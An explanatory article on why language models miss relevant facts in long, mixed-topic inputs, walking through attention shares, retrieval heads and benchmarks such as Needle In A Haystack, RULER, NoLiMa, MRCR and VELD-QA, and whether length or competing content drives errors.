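# Why language models miss relevant facts in long, mixed-topic contexts, and when explicit structure helps

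## How a language model finds a fact in its input

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from the text before it. People often put a contract, a year of emails or a set of reports into the model's input and ask a question about it. A model that answers correctly from a single page can miss the sentence it needs when that page is among several hundred on mixed subjects, even when all of those pages fit in the input. Researchers have proposed several causes, and people who build with the models have tried adding headings, labels and other visible structure to help. Both the causes and the remedies depend on how a model finds information in its input, and the basic mechanism is simple enough to work through by hand.

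### Tokens and the context

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that a million tokens hold roughly 555,000 words with its current tokenizer and about 750,000 with earlier ones, so two models with the same token limit may accept quite different amounts of text.

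The context is all the text a model has for one answer, including the question, the instructions, the documents and any earlier conversation. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", as opposed to the text the model learned from in training. The answer and any reasoning the model writes before it also take up room in the context. The context window is the limit on the total. It is a million tokens for Anthropic's current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a limit of 1,050,000 tokens, and the input can fill at most 922,000 of them.

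If an input is too long, Anthropic's API returns an error. Some chat applications instead drop the oldest text, so the model no longer has access to the facts in it. More puzzlingly, models can also miss facts that are still in the context when the input is under the limit. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows.

### One folder, one question

Suppose a small manufacturer has a folder of supply contracts, emails and laboratory reports, and someone asks when the supply contract with a firm named Orrin Glass ends. One clause in one contract gives the date, 30 June 2027.

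Software puts the folder into the context by joining its documents end to end into a single sequence of tokens. Unless someone adds tokens to mark where each document begins and ends, the last line of an email runs straight into the first line of a lab report. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends wrapping each document in a pair of tags, with its source noted inside, and placing long documents above the question.

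Experimenters usually treat such a context as a series of passages of about a paragraph each. The gold passage contains the answer, which here is the clause with the date. Every other passage is a distractor, and distractors vary greatly in how much they can hinder a model. A hard distractor is close enough to the question in wording or topic for a model to mistake it for the gold passage. Those in the folder include an email from the negotiations that proposes 31 March 2027 as the end date, the matching clause in another supplier's contract, and a lab report on Orrin's glass with a date at the top. A random distractor is a real passage chosen without regard to the question, such as a paragraph on calibrating a furnace. Neutral filler adds length and could not answer the question. It is useful in experiments, but real folders don't contain it. A passage's type depends on the question, so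 the calibration paragraph would be the gold passage if the question were about the furnace.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, used all of these in tests of question answering over Wikipedia. Their filler repeated a few sentences that began "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Their random distractors were arbitrary Wikipedia passages, and their hard distractors were passages that a keyword search had ranked as relevant to the question. They used a language model to find and remove any hard distractors that contained the answer, even in paraphrase. Without this check, some hard distractors would have served as extra gold passages and made the test easier.

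A folder may also be too large for the context, or too expensive to send in full. A search system, the retriever, then selects some passages, and a model, the reader, answers from them. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied this arrangement with passages of at most 100 tokens. When an answer is wrong, it matters which of the two failed, because the reader cannot use a clause that the retriever missed. The retriever ranks passages by how well they fit the question, so the passages it returns besides the gold passage tend to be hard distractors.

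### From scores to shares

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. The transformer's central operation, attention, carries information from one position in the text to another.

For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what would be useful at this point in the text, the key describes what the token offers for matching, and the value is the content it passes on. To write the next token of its answer, the model compares the query at the last position with the key of every token so far. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results (a dot product), and divides by the square root of the lists' length to keep the numbers manageable. This gives one score per token. A function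 called softmax then turns the scores into shares by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Finally, the model adds up the values, each weighted by its share, and passes the sum on to the rest of the network.

If each passage had a single score, the gold passage's share of the attention would be

`share = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(s_j))`

where `s*` is the score of the gold passage, `s_j` is the score of distractor j, and the sum runs over all the distractors. Real scores belong to tokens, and a passage's attention share is the sum over its tokens, but for passages of similar length the simplified version behaves in much the same way. Here it is with four passages from the folder and invented scores:

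| Passage | Type | Score | exp(score) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract clause with the end date | Gold passage | 4 | 54.6 | 71.2% |
| Email proposing another end date | Hard distractor | 3 | 20.1 | 26.2% |
| Paragraph on furnace calibration | Random distractor | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3% |
| Email about parking spaces | Random distractor | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3% |

Without the negotiation email, the gold passage would get 96.5% of the attention. The email lowers that share by about 25 percentage points, whereas one more poor match like the parking email would lower it by less than two. It would take about twenty poor matches to have the same effect as the negotiation email, because its score is 3 higher than theirs and e³ is about 20.

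A passage's share depends only on the gaps between its score and the others. Adding ten to every score in the table would change none of the shares, so a high score helps only if other scores are lower. Many poor matches can still together outweigh a good one. If the gold passage scores 4 and a thousand other passages score 0, its share falls to about 5%. Real models may do better or worse than this, depending on how large a gap they learned in training to put between the scores of good and poor matches, which has to be measured.

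The shares must sum to one, so a model cannot lower all of its attention weights together, even when no token should get much attention (*Affine-Scaled Attention*, 2026). If the contract were missing from the folder, the email's score would still be 3, but its share would rise from 26% to 91%, because only the passages about the furnace and the parking spaces would be left to compete with it. A large share therefore shows that a passage scored higher than the others, but not that it fits the question.

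Another restriction is that a token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the documents come before the question, the model has to compute the keys and values of the contract clause without any influence from the question. Liu and colleagues tried putting the question both before and after the material. This made the models nearly perfect at an artificial task, looking up the random string paired with a given random string, but it changed the pattern of results very little on questions over several documents. The models were from 2023, but the contrast suggests that not knowing the question in advance is only a small part of the problem with real text.

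### Retrieval heads

A transformer runs this computation many times. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, or 1,024 in all, and each divides its attention differently. An average over all the heads would be a poor measure of whether the model found the clause, because most heads do something other than long-range lookup.

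In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that copy facts from the input. They hid a sentence in unrelated text and asked the model a question that the sentence answered. For each token of the answer, they checked which heads gave their largest share of attention to that same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the sentence that it copied in this way. In every model they examined, only about 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the cutoff for a retrieval head. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's result on the task below 50 out of 100, while disabling random heads did much less harm. The models still wrote fluently without their top retrieval heads, but they missed the hidden fact. For example, when the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich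 in Dolores Park, one model recommended going to the beach.

Newer models also depend on retrieval heads. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found that 4 to 9% of attention heads were retrieval heads in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of these models, disabling the 87 retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect.

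When undamaged models failed, Wu and colleagues sometimes saw that the retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong part of the text, so the model extracted something irrelevant. In other cases, the heads put most of their attention on the first token of the input, which often receives attention when no other token is a better target, and the model made something up. A wrong answer of 31 March 2027 would look like the first kind of failure, and a date that appears nowhere in the folder would look like the second.

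Which heads count as retrieval heads depends on how they are identified, and it changes from token to token. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) picked heads by how much attention the question's tokens gave to the gold passage, since a head can match by meaning without copying a word. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this measure were also in the top 32 by copying, and disabling the top heads by attention did far more damage to lookup than disabling the top heads by copying. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the same model's copying heads from token to token. About 13 were active at any one moment, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at some point.

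Where lookup can happen also depends on a model's design. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models in which three out of every four layers can reach back only 512 tokens, so only the remaining layers have direct access to a clause hundreds of pages earlier. Most of the retrieval heads in their smaller models were already present after training on short texts, before any training on long ones. Using the same budget for fewer heads with longer queries, keys and values raised their 3-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of long-context tests from 36 to 51. In the smaller models, lengthening the queries and keys helped more than lengthening the values. This is weak evidence that the bottleneck may be more in matching queries to keys than in carrying the content across, since repeated training runs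 differed by several points.

### What grows when a context grows

Suppose someone asks about the Orrin Glass date with only the contract in the context, then asks again with the whole folder. The second context is longer and contains more near-matches, because the folder includes other contracts with end dates and emails about them. It also draws on more sources, each with its own format and vocabulary. The evidence for some questions is more spread out, too. For example, checking whether the lab finished its tests before the contract ended requires one date from a report and another from the contract, perhaps three hundred pages apart.

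If the second answer is wrong, any of these could be the reason, and we can't tell which from ordinary use. Some experiments have the same problem. Liu and colleagues lengthened their contexts from 10 to 30 documents by adding the passages their retriever had ranked as most relevant, which increased the length, the number of near-matches and the number of documents together. That was reasonable for their main question of where in the context the gold passage should stand, but it can't show the effect of length alone. Gao and colleagues kept the length fixed and varied only the proportion of hard distractors. Testing length requires adding neutral filler while keeping everything else the same. To test the number of sources, an experimenter can divide the same amount of text among more documents. To test the spread of evidence, they can move the same passages further apart without adding text.

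## What needle-in-a-haystack tests measure

The best-known test of long contexts is *Needle In A Haystack*, for which Greg Kamradt published the code in November 2023. As in Wu and colleagues' work on retrieval heads, the tester hides one sentence (the needle) in unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. The tester repeats this with the needle at different depths and with haystacks of different lengths. Kamradt used essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack and advice about a sandwich in Dolores Park, San Francisco, as the needle.

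Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show the results as grids. The GPT-4 grid covers 15 needle depths and 15 input lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. GPT-4 found the needle in most cells, but it began to fail in long inputs when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way through. The Claude 2.1 grid covers 35 depths and 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens, and the model's accuracy fell as the input grew.

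Those results are now outdated. In 2026, the website CodingFleet listed scores of 96% for GPT-5.5 and 99% for Gemini 3 for finding a single needle in a million tokens.

### Why a high score is easy to get

A model that fails Kamradt's test is unlikely to cope with a folder of contracts, but one that passes may not cope either, because the needle is much easier to find than a clause in a contract. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues pointed out in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) that the needle is easier to retrieve because it has nothing to do with the text around it. Someone skimming the essays might notice the sentence about a sandwich even without knowing the question.

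The needle also contains nine of the ten words in the question from Kamradt's code, "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" Chroma, a company that makes search software, calls the test "a simple lexical retrieval task", meaning a model can pass it by matching words.

A model can find a match this easy even in a very long haystack. Using invented scores again, a needle that scores 10 gets about 96% of the attention among a thousand passages that score 0. Adding one near-copy that scores 9 would cut the needle's share to 71%. Kamradt's test has no close competitors like this, but the folder with the Orrin Glass contract has several.

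### Moving the gold passage among real ones

Liu and colleagues had already run a harder test before Kamradt's appeared. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, and gave each model the Wikipedia passage with the answer among 9, 19 or 29 hard distractors. Then they moved the gold passage to different places in the list. They also measured accuracy with no passages at all, and with only the gold passage. With 20 passages in total, two of the models got these percentages right:

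| Model | No passages | Gold passage alone | Gold first of 20 | Gold tenth | Gold last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 53.8 | 63.2 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 60.1 |

Accuracy is highest when the answer is near the beginning or end of the input and lowest when it is in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse with the answer in the tenth passage than with no passages at all, so the surrounding text hurt its accuracy more than the answer helped.

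The Claude-1.3 results deserve as much attention as the famous U-shaped curve. Moving the gold passage changed that model's accuracy by only about 4 points, while adding 19 distractors lowered it by at least 16 points wherever the passage stood. The same model was nearly perfect at looking up one random string among 300 key-value pairs, so it could find an exact match but had trouble answering questions over similar passages.

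When Liu and colleagues replaced the hard distractors with random Wikipedia passages, every model improved, but accuracy still followed a U-shaped curve, so hard distractors do not fully explain it. The curve's shape also varied by model. The smallest Llama 2 model was most accurate when the relevant passage was near the end of the input, while the two larger ones were most accurate when it was near either end. All of these models date from 2023, and current models may have weak spots in different places.

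### Adding near-copies and more needles

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps the artificial needle but makes the task harder. Its needles assign a "magic number" to a word, so they are easy to generate in any number. In one version, the context also contains needles for other words, and the model has to return the number for the word it was asked about. In other versions, it has to return every number assigned to one word, or the numbers for several words. RULER also includes tasks other than lookup, such as following a chain of variable assignments, finding the most common words in a list and answering questions over mixed paragraphs.

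Hsieh and colleagues ran 17 models on 13 tasks, with 500 examples of each task at each length. At 4,000 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B all averaged about 97%. At 128,000 tokens, Gemini averaged 94.4%, GPT-4 81.2%, Llama 66.6% and Qwen2 53.7%. Nearly all 17 models had scored almost perfectly on the plain needle test, so that test did not show the large differences between them. However, these averages combine lookup tasks with counting and tracing tasks, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

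In tests of Yi-34B, Hsieh and colleagues increased the number of near-copies of the needle until they filled the whole context. At 256,000 tokens, this lowered the model's score by about 40 points. The context length did not change, so the near-copies must have caused the drop. Yi often returned a number from close to the right needle, so it may have found the approximate location but not the exact one.

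### Removing the shared words

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) went back to a single needle and removed the words it shared with the question. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), which used NoLiMa to test whether added tags help, the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" A model can connect the two only by using the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. The haystack comes from books.

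Modarressi and colleagues also asked the questions with very short contexts, to check whether each model knew the geography involved. GPT-4o got 99.3% right in short contexts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, so missing geographic knowledge doesn't explain the drop. GPT-4o was one of the better models. Most of the others fell below half of their short-context scores at 32,000 tokens, although all of them were supposed to handle at least 128,000.

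Small models still do poorly on NoLiMa, where the question and the answer share few words. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two of them. As the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% to 17.2%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. Over the same lengths, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% on a question-answering task that mixed documents containing the answer with other documents. The model's apparent ability to use 32,000 tokens therefore depends heavily on how closely the wording of the question matches the answer.

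Modarressi and colleagues found that words shared with the question helped models when they appeared in the needle but hurt performance when they appeared in a distractor. For example, someone might ask when the Orrin deal "ends", while the contract in the folder says that the agreement "terminates" on 30 June 2027. If the negotiation email uses the word "ends", that match could lead the model to the email instead of the contract.

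### Questions that take several steps

Models can also fail a lookup because they answer without writing out enough intermediate steps. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, found that models with nearly perfect scores on standard retrieval tests failed at some basic retrieval tasks when they had to answer directly, but could do them well if a suitable prompt led them to write out enough steps.

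Writing out intermediate steps should help with some questions about the folder, such as "Which contracts end before July 2027?" No single clause matches this question. A model has to find each end date and compare it with July 2027, and "30 June 2027" doesn't resemble "before July 2027" as closely as two mentions of the same name resemble each other. If the model writes the dates down first, it can answer through a series of easier lookups followed by a comparison.

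Reasoning step by step doesn't fix every failure. On NoLiMa, asking a model to reason before answering raised its scores, but they still fell as the context grew longer. NoLiMa also tested models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, on the hardest needles. Even these models fell below half of their short-context scores at 32,000 tokens. This may be because a model can only reason about the needle after attending to it, so if the first lookup fails, the later steps use the wrong material.

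### Multi-needle scores in 2026

Developers now often report results on Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution (MRCR). The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user makes many similar requests, and the model must reproduce one particular reply. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example of the second poem about tapirs. In the eight-needle version, several other replies closely resemble each correct one, and the model has to keep track of their order as well as their subject.

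CodingFleet lists scores of 74.0% for GPT-5.5, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens. Scores thus differed by about 50 points among models that all accept a million tokens, and Opus 4.7 scored much lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. CodingFleet attributes the drop to a deliberate trade-off for honesty. That would make sense if Opus 4.7 more often declined to answer when it was unsure, but the score alone isn't enough to confirm it.

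By September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 98.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, according to AnotherWrapper's *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)*. That score isn't comparable with those above because the inputs are shorter, but it leaves little room for improvement at that length. None of these scores is for the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the million-token figures are probably out of date.

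MRCR is a much better guide than Kamradt's test to how a model will handle a folder of mixed documents, because it contains near-matches. But each test is still a single conversation in one format, and the request specifies exactly which item to return. A high score doesn't show that a model can tell a signed contract from a draft, or a lab report from an email that quotes it.

### Supporting pages or the whole document

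A more direct approach is to compare a model's answers about real documents when it gets only the relevant pages with its answers when it gets the whole document. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) made this comparison. Its annotators wrote 15,000 questions about 5,859 PDFs, including financial reports, research papers and manuals. For nearly every question, they also marked the pages that support the answer, which make up a median of 1.7% of the document.

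Sourati and colleagues gave page images to nine models and tested them on 1,452 of the questions. A partly correct answer counted as half. Without any pages, no model scored above 21.4%, so the models could not have answered most questions from memory. With pages, the scores were:

| Model | Supporting pages only (%) | All pages (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 79.1 | 2.6 |
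| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2 | 78.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 75.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 56.0 | 18.0 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9 | 53.2 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 46.1 | 24.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 64.6 | 56.6 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B IT | 39.1 | 28.2 | 10.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and MUSE Glimmer appear to match or nearly match GPT-5.5 when given the right pages, but they fall far behind it when given the whole document. The strongest models do only slightly worse with the whole document, and most of their remaining errors occur even when they are given the right pages.

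The "all pages" figures don't measure the effect of one long input, because the model read PDFs of more than eight pages in batches and then combined its findings. It could therefore also lose facts between batches. A third of the benchmark's questions are about one-page charts, where the supporting page is the whole document, which makes the differences in the table smaller.

Tables were the hardest material. Sourati and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 separately and found that, given the supporting pages, it was only 27.7% accurate on tables from financial reports. Accuracy rose to 68.5% when they added a typed copy of the tables to the same pages, which shows that the model had the right pages but could not read them reliably.

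### Different ways to be wrong

Test scores usually count all wrong answers the same, although they may need different remedies. Yi-34B often returned a number from a near-copy of the right passage. Better labels might help with such errors, for example by showing which document in a folder is the signed contract.

Labels are less likely to help a model that finds the right page but misreads it. Sourati and colleagues also gave their models three pages chosen by a retriever. When these included every supporting page, Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 19.9 points lower than with the supporting pages alone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.9 points lower. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but gave the wrong value. Three pages is a short context, so a little extra material was enough to interfere. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 2 to 4 points under the same conditions.

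A model may also ignore the context and answer from what it learned in training. As Hsieh and colleagues added more paragraphs to their question-answering task, Yi's accuracy approached its accuracy with no paragraphs, and some of its wrong answers matched those it gave without any text. When asked for the most common words in a list, Mistral 7B sometimes gave words like "the" and "a", which are common in English generally. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a way to detect this by using needles that contradict common knowledge and requiring the model to cite the needle as evidence.

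Omissions are harder for a user to notice than errors, because every fact in the answer may be correct. Someone who asks for every contract that ends in 2027 and gets four of six has no sign that two are missing. When Hsieh and colleagues asked the language model Yi for eight numbers instead of one, its score dropped by about 15 points. When several numbers were assigned to the same word, Yi often repeated some and left out others. LangChain, a company that makes software for building on language models, also found that performance got worse as it asked for more facts.

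A refusal makes a model's failure visible, but many benchmarks reveal little about refusals, either because they count them as ordinary errors or because the testers prevent them. In RULER, Hsieh and colleagues supplied the first words of each answer, partly to stop models from refusing, so the results can't show how often a model would have said it couldn't find the number.

Models that search for information over many steps can also give up too soon. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four open models that ran searches and read pages while the results and the models' own reasoning accumulated in the context. They classified each search by whether the model gave up, answered while admitting uncertainty, answered confidently, or ran out of context space or turns before answering. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web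 questions, GLM-4.7 gave up or gave a wrong answer while admitting uncertainty in 58.2% of searches, and Qwen3.5 did so in 53.4%. Neither model ran out of context space or turns in any of these searches.

This differs somewhat from missing a planted sentence, since the answer may never have entered the context. Hard questions also lead to longer searches, which could make length look more harmful than it is. Xia and colleagues checked for this by running each question five times. Among the failed attempts, these endings were common even for questions that the model usually got right. They were generally more frequent in longer searches with a similar proportion of steps that led nowhere, and in searches of similar length with a higher proportion of such steps.

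Telling the models to keep searching barely reduced how often they gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer. GLM-4.7's rate fell from 58.2% to 57.8%. Shortening the context worked better. When Qwen3.5 summarized its history each time it reached 32,000 tokens, its rate was only 2.4%, and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 46.6%. But it also made more than twice as many searches and page visits, and 38% of its attempts now ended without an answer.

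## Whether length alone lowers accuracy

A longer folder usually contains more near-matches, but length and near-matches need different remedies. If near-matches cause the errors, a label that distinguishes the signed contract from the negotiation email could help. If extra tokens lower accuracy whatever they contain, a label makes the problem slightly worse, and it would be better to give the model less text.

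Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argued in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that length itself hurts performance. They reported that models did worse on long inputs even when they could repeat all the relevant text, when the filler was only spaces, and when the models could not attend to the filler.

### Models that can recite the evidence

Du and colleagues took short problems that models can often solve, split each into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. One task gave the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three of them. The others came from the tests GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (short programming problems). For MMLU, the evidence was the text of the problem and the question was the list of four options.

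This is how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler:

| Task | Score without filler (%) | Essays | Spaces | Spaces before the evidence | Hidden filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of three variables | 96.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU | 63.2 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

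The scores without filler come from the essay experiment, and those in the other experiments differed from them by up to 2.3 points. The essay experiment used Paul Graham's essays, as Kamradt's needle test did. Much of the accuracy loss appeared with relatively little filler. Adding 7,500 tokens of essays cut Llama's accuracy on the sums from 96% to 37%. The other open model, Mistral-7B, lost between 20 and 66 points with 30,000 tokens of essays.

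To check that the models could find the evidence, Du and colleagues asked them in separate runs to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. Llama recited 97% of the MMLU problems correctly both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, but its accuracy at answering them fell from 63% to 39%. Retrieval wasn't perfect on every task, despite the paper's title. On the sums, correct recitations fell from 100% to 83%, but that drop is much too small to explain the 85-point loss in accuracy.

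These results rule out the simplest explanation, that the model could no longer reach the evidence, but they don't show that it used the evidence when it answered. Reciting is a series of easy lookups, because each copied word helps the model find the next one. On the MMLU questions, the model had to give the number of the correct option straight away, so it had to draw on the whole problem at once. Yu and colleagues similarly found that models failed some lookups when they answered directly but succeeded when they wrote out more steps.

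### Spaces as filler

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. Llama still lost between 7 and 48 points. In another test, they put the spaces before the evidence and the question right after it, which kept the distance between evidence and question constant as the input grew. Llama lost between 7 and 20 points, and Mistral between 8 and 17, so that distance can't be the whole cause of the drop.

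The larger commercial models of the time did much better. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, 1 point on MMLU, 3 on HumanEval and 7 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 points on any task and gained 6 on GSM8K. However, an older Claude model's MMLU score fell from 82% to under 15%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so in many cases the model probably refused to answer or used a form that the scoring didn't accept. Either would be a failure for a user, but we can't infer much from it about whether the model could still reason.

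Spaces may also be less neutral than they look. Ordinary text doesn't contain thousands of them in a row, so a model has had little chance to learn to ignore them. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Yinuo Liu, 2026; not the Liu of *Lost in the Middle*) compared spaces with neutral text on MMLU. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, scored 59.1% without filler. When filler brought the input to 4,096 tokens, the model scored 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with spaces. At 2,048 tokens, spaces didn't cause a drop like this.

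For that model, nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from what the filler was made of. Spaces also lower accuracy, so filler doesn't have to be confusing to hurt. But a loss with spaces is poor evidence that the same amount of ordinary text would hurt as much.

### Four contexts for one lookup

Liu's main experiments used a simpler task than Du and colleagues did. Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about the river's code. The noun is the key and the number is its value. For each trial, Liu built four contexts with the same evidence and question. One was short, and the other three were the same length and had the evidence at the same position.

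The score was the probability that the model gave to the correct code. The loss is the natural logarithm of how many times less likely the code became than in the short context, measured in units called nats. With a loss of 1.2 nats, the correct code is about 30% as likely as before, and with a loss of 4.76 it is less than 1% as likely. These are the median losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, with random numbers as the neutral filler:

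| Context | What surrounds the evidence | Loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Nothing | 0 |
| Neutral | Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence | 0.004 |
| Masked | The same filler, hidden from attention | 1.20 |
| Competing | Sentences of the same form about nouns drawn at random | 4.76 |

With any of the three neutral fillers, the model's accuracy stayed between 96% and 100% from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With competing sentences, it was between 11% and 21%. For this model and this task, length had almost no effect on accuracy, but competing content removed most of it.

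Liu tested five open models with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, but the result for neutral filler at 32,000 tokens comes from only one of them. Three others showed the same pattern up to 4,000 tokens. The fifth, OLMo-2-1B, was a mild exception, as its accuracy was 91% with only 2,048 tokens of neutral filler.

### Rival values and shared format

Most of the competing sentences gave the code of another noun, so they resembled the evidence only in format. But Liu drew the nouns at random from a list of 51, so some sentences gave a second code for the river. These rival values caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

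In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens without a rival value, the five models' accuracy was 97% to 100%. With at least one rival, it was 25% to 52%. Loss also grew with the number of rivals at a fixed length. At 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss was 0.03 nats with no rival, 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two and 3.45 with six or more. The number of sentences that shared only the format explained less than 0.3% of the variation in loss.

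*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) found the same divide. Accuracy stayed at 100% with up to 100 sentences of generic filler, or of codes with a different label such as "backup code". It fell close to zero when the same number of sentences were worded exactly like the evidence but contained other numbers.

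Much of the loss in both experiments is what any reader would incur from a contradictory text. If a context gives two codes for the river in identical sentences, the model cannot tell from the context which one the experimenter counts as correct. A reader that gave both an equal chance would lose 0.69 nats (the logarithm of 2). One that gave either code a 90% chance for no good reason would lose 1.20 on average, which is most of the 1.37 that Liu measured. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 rival codes per context, and an even split among that many would account for about 3.9 of the 4.76 nats. In the Orrin Glass folder, the contract and the email also give different end dates, but the email describes its date as a proposal, so a careful reader can tell which one counts.

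Liu's data also cannot show whether shared format alone lowers accuracy in longer contexts, because every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival value. It may well do so, as it did when Hsieh and colleagues filled Yi-34B's context with near-copies that gave numbers for other words.

### Attention share as a predictor

Liu also measured attention share directly. For each model, Liu found the eight attention heads that attended most to the evidence in the short context, then averaged the share of attention those heads gave it in every other context. The average was between 51% and 77% in the short contexts and between 17% and 31% in the competing ones.

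Attention share was clearly a better predictor of loss than length. Across 126,473 trials at lengths of 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of attention share accounted for 35 to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length accounted for 2 to 8%. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the figures were 32% and 2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 33% and 3% for Llama-3.2-3B. Length varied only fourfold within each range, which limited how much variation it could account for.

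Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost no accuracy until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 35%, and below that its accuracy dropped steeply. Attention to the evidence can apparently fall to about half its normal level before a model's answers get worse.

This is a correlation, because Liu did not change the attention to see whether the answers changed with it. The correlation also comes mostly from contexts with rival values. In contexts without them, where losses were small, attention share explained only 2 to 10% of the variation. Attention share is therefore a good sign of whether a contradictory sentence is overriding the evidence, but a weak sign of other failures.

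### Hiding the filler

In one experiment, Du and colleagues masked the filler, which sets its attention share to zero, so that Llama and Mistral could attend only to the evidence and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy still fell by 8 to 50 points. Since the masked filler couldn't distract the models, length seems to be the only cause left.

However, Llama lost more points with masked filler than with visible spaces (20 versus 7 on GSM8K, and 50 versus 32 on HumanEval). Removing a distraction should not make a model worse, so these results suggest that masking does some harm of its own.

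That harm probably comes from how models represent position. Llama, Qwen and many other models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each token's query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them as well as on their content. Masking hides the filler but doesn't change the position numbers, so the model in effect gets a short text whose numbering jumps by 30,000 partway through.

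Language models get little training on tokens that are far apart. In a training text of 2,048 tokens, 2,047 pairs of tokens are next to each other, but only one pair is 2,047 positions apart. Many training texts are also short, which makes long distances even rarer. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024), An, Zhang and colleagues trained two models from scratch and found that the length each could handle depended on how often distances of that size appeared in its training data.

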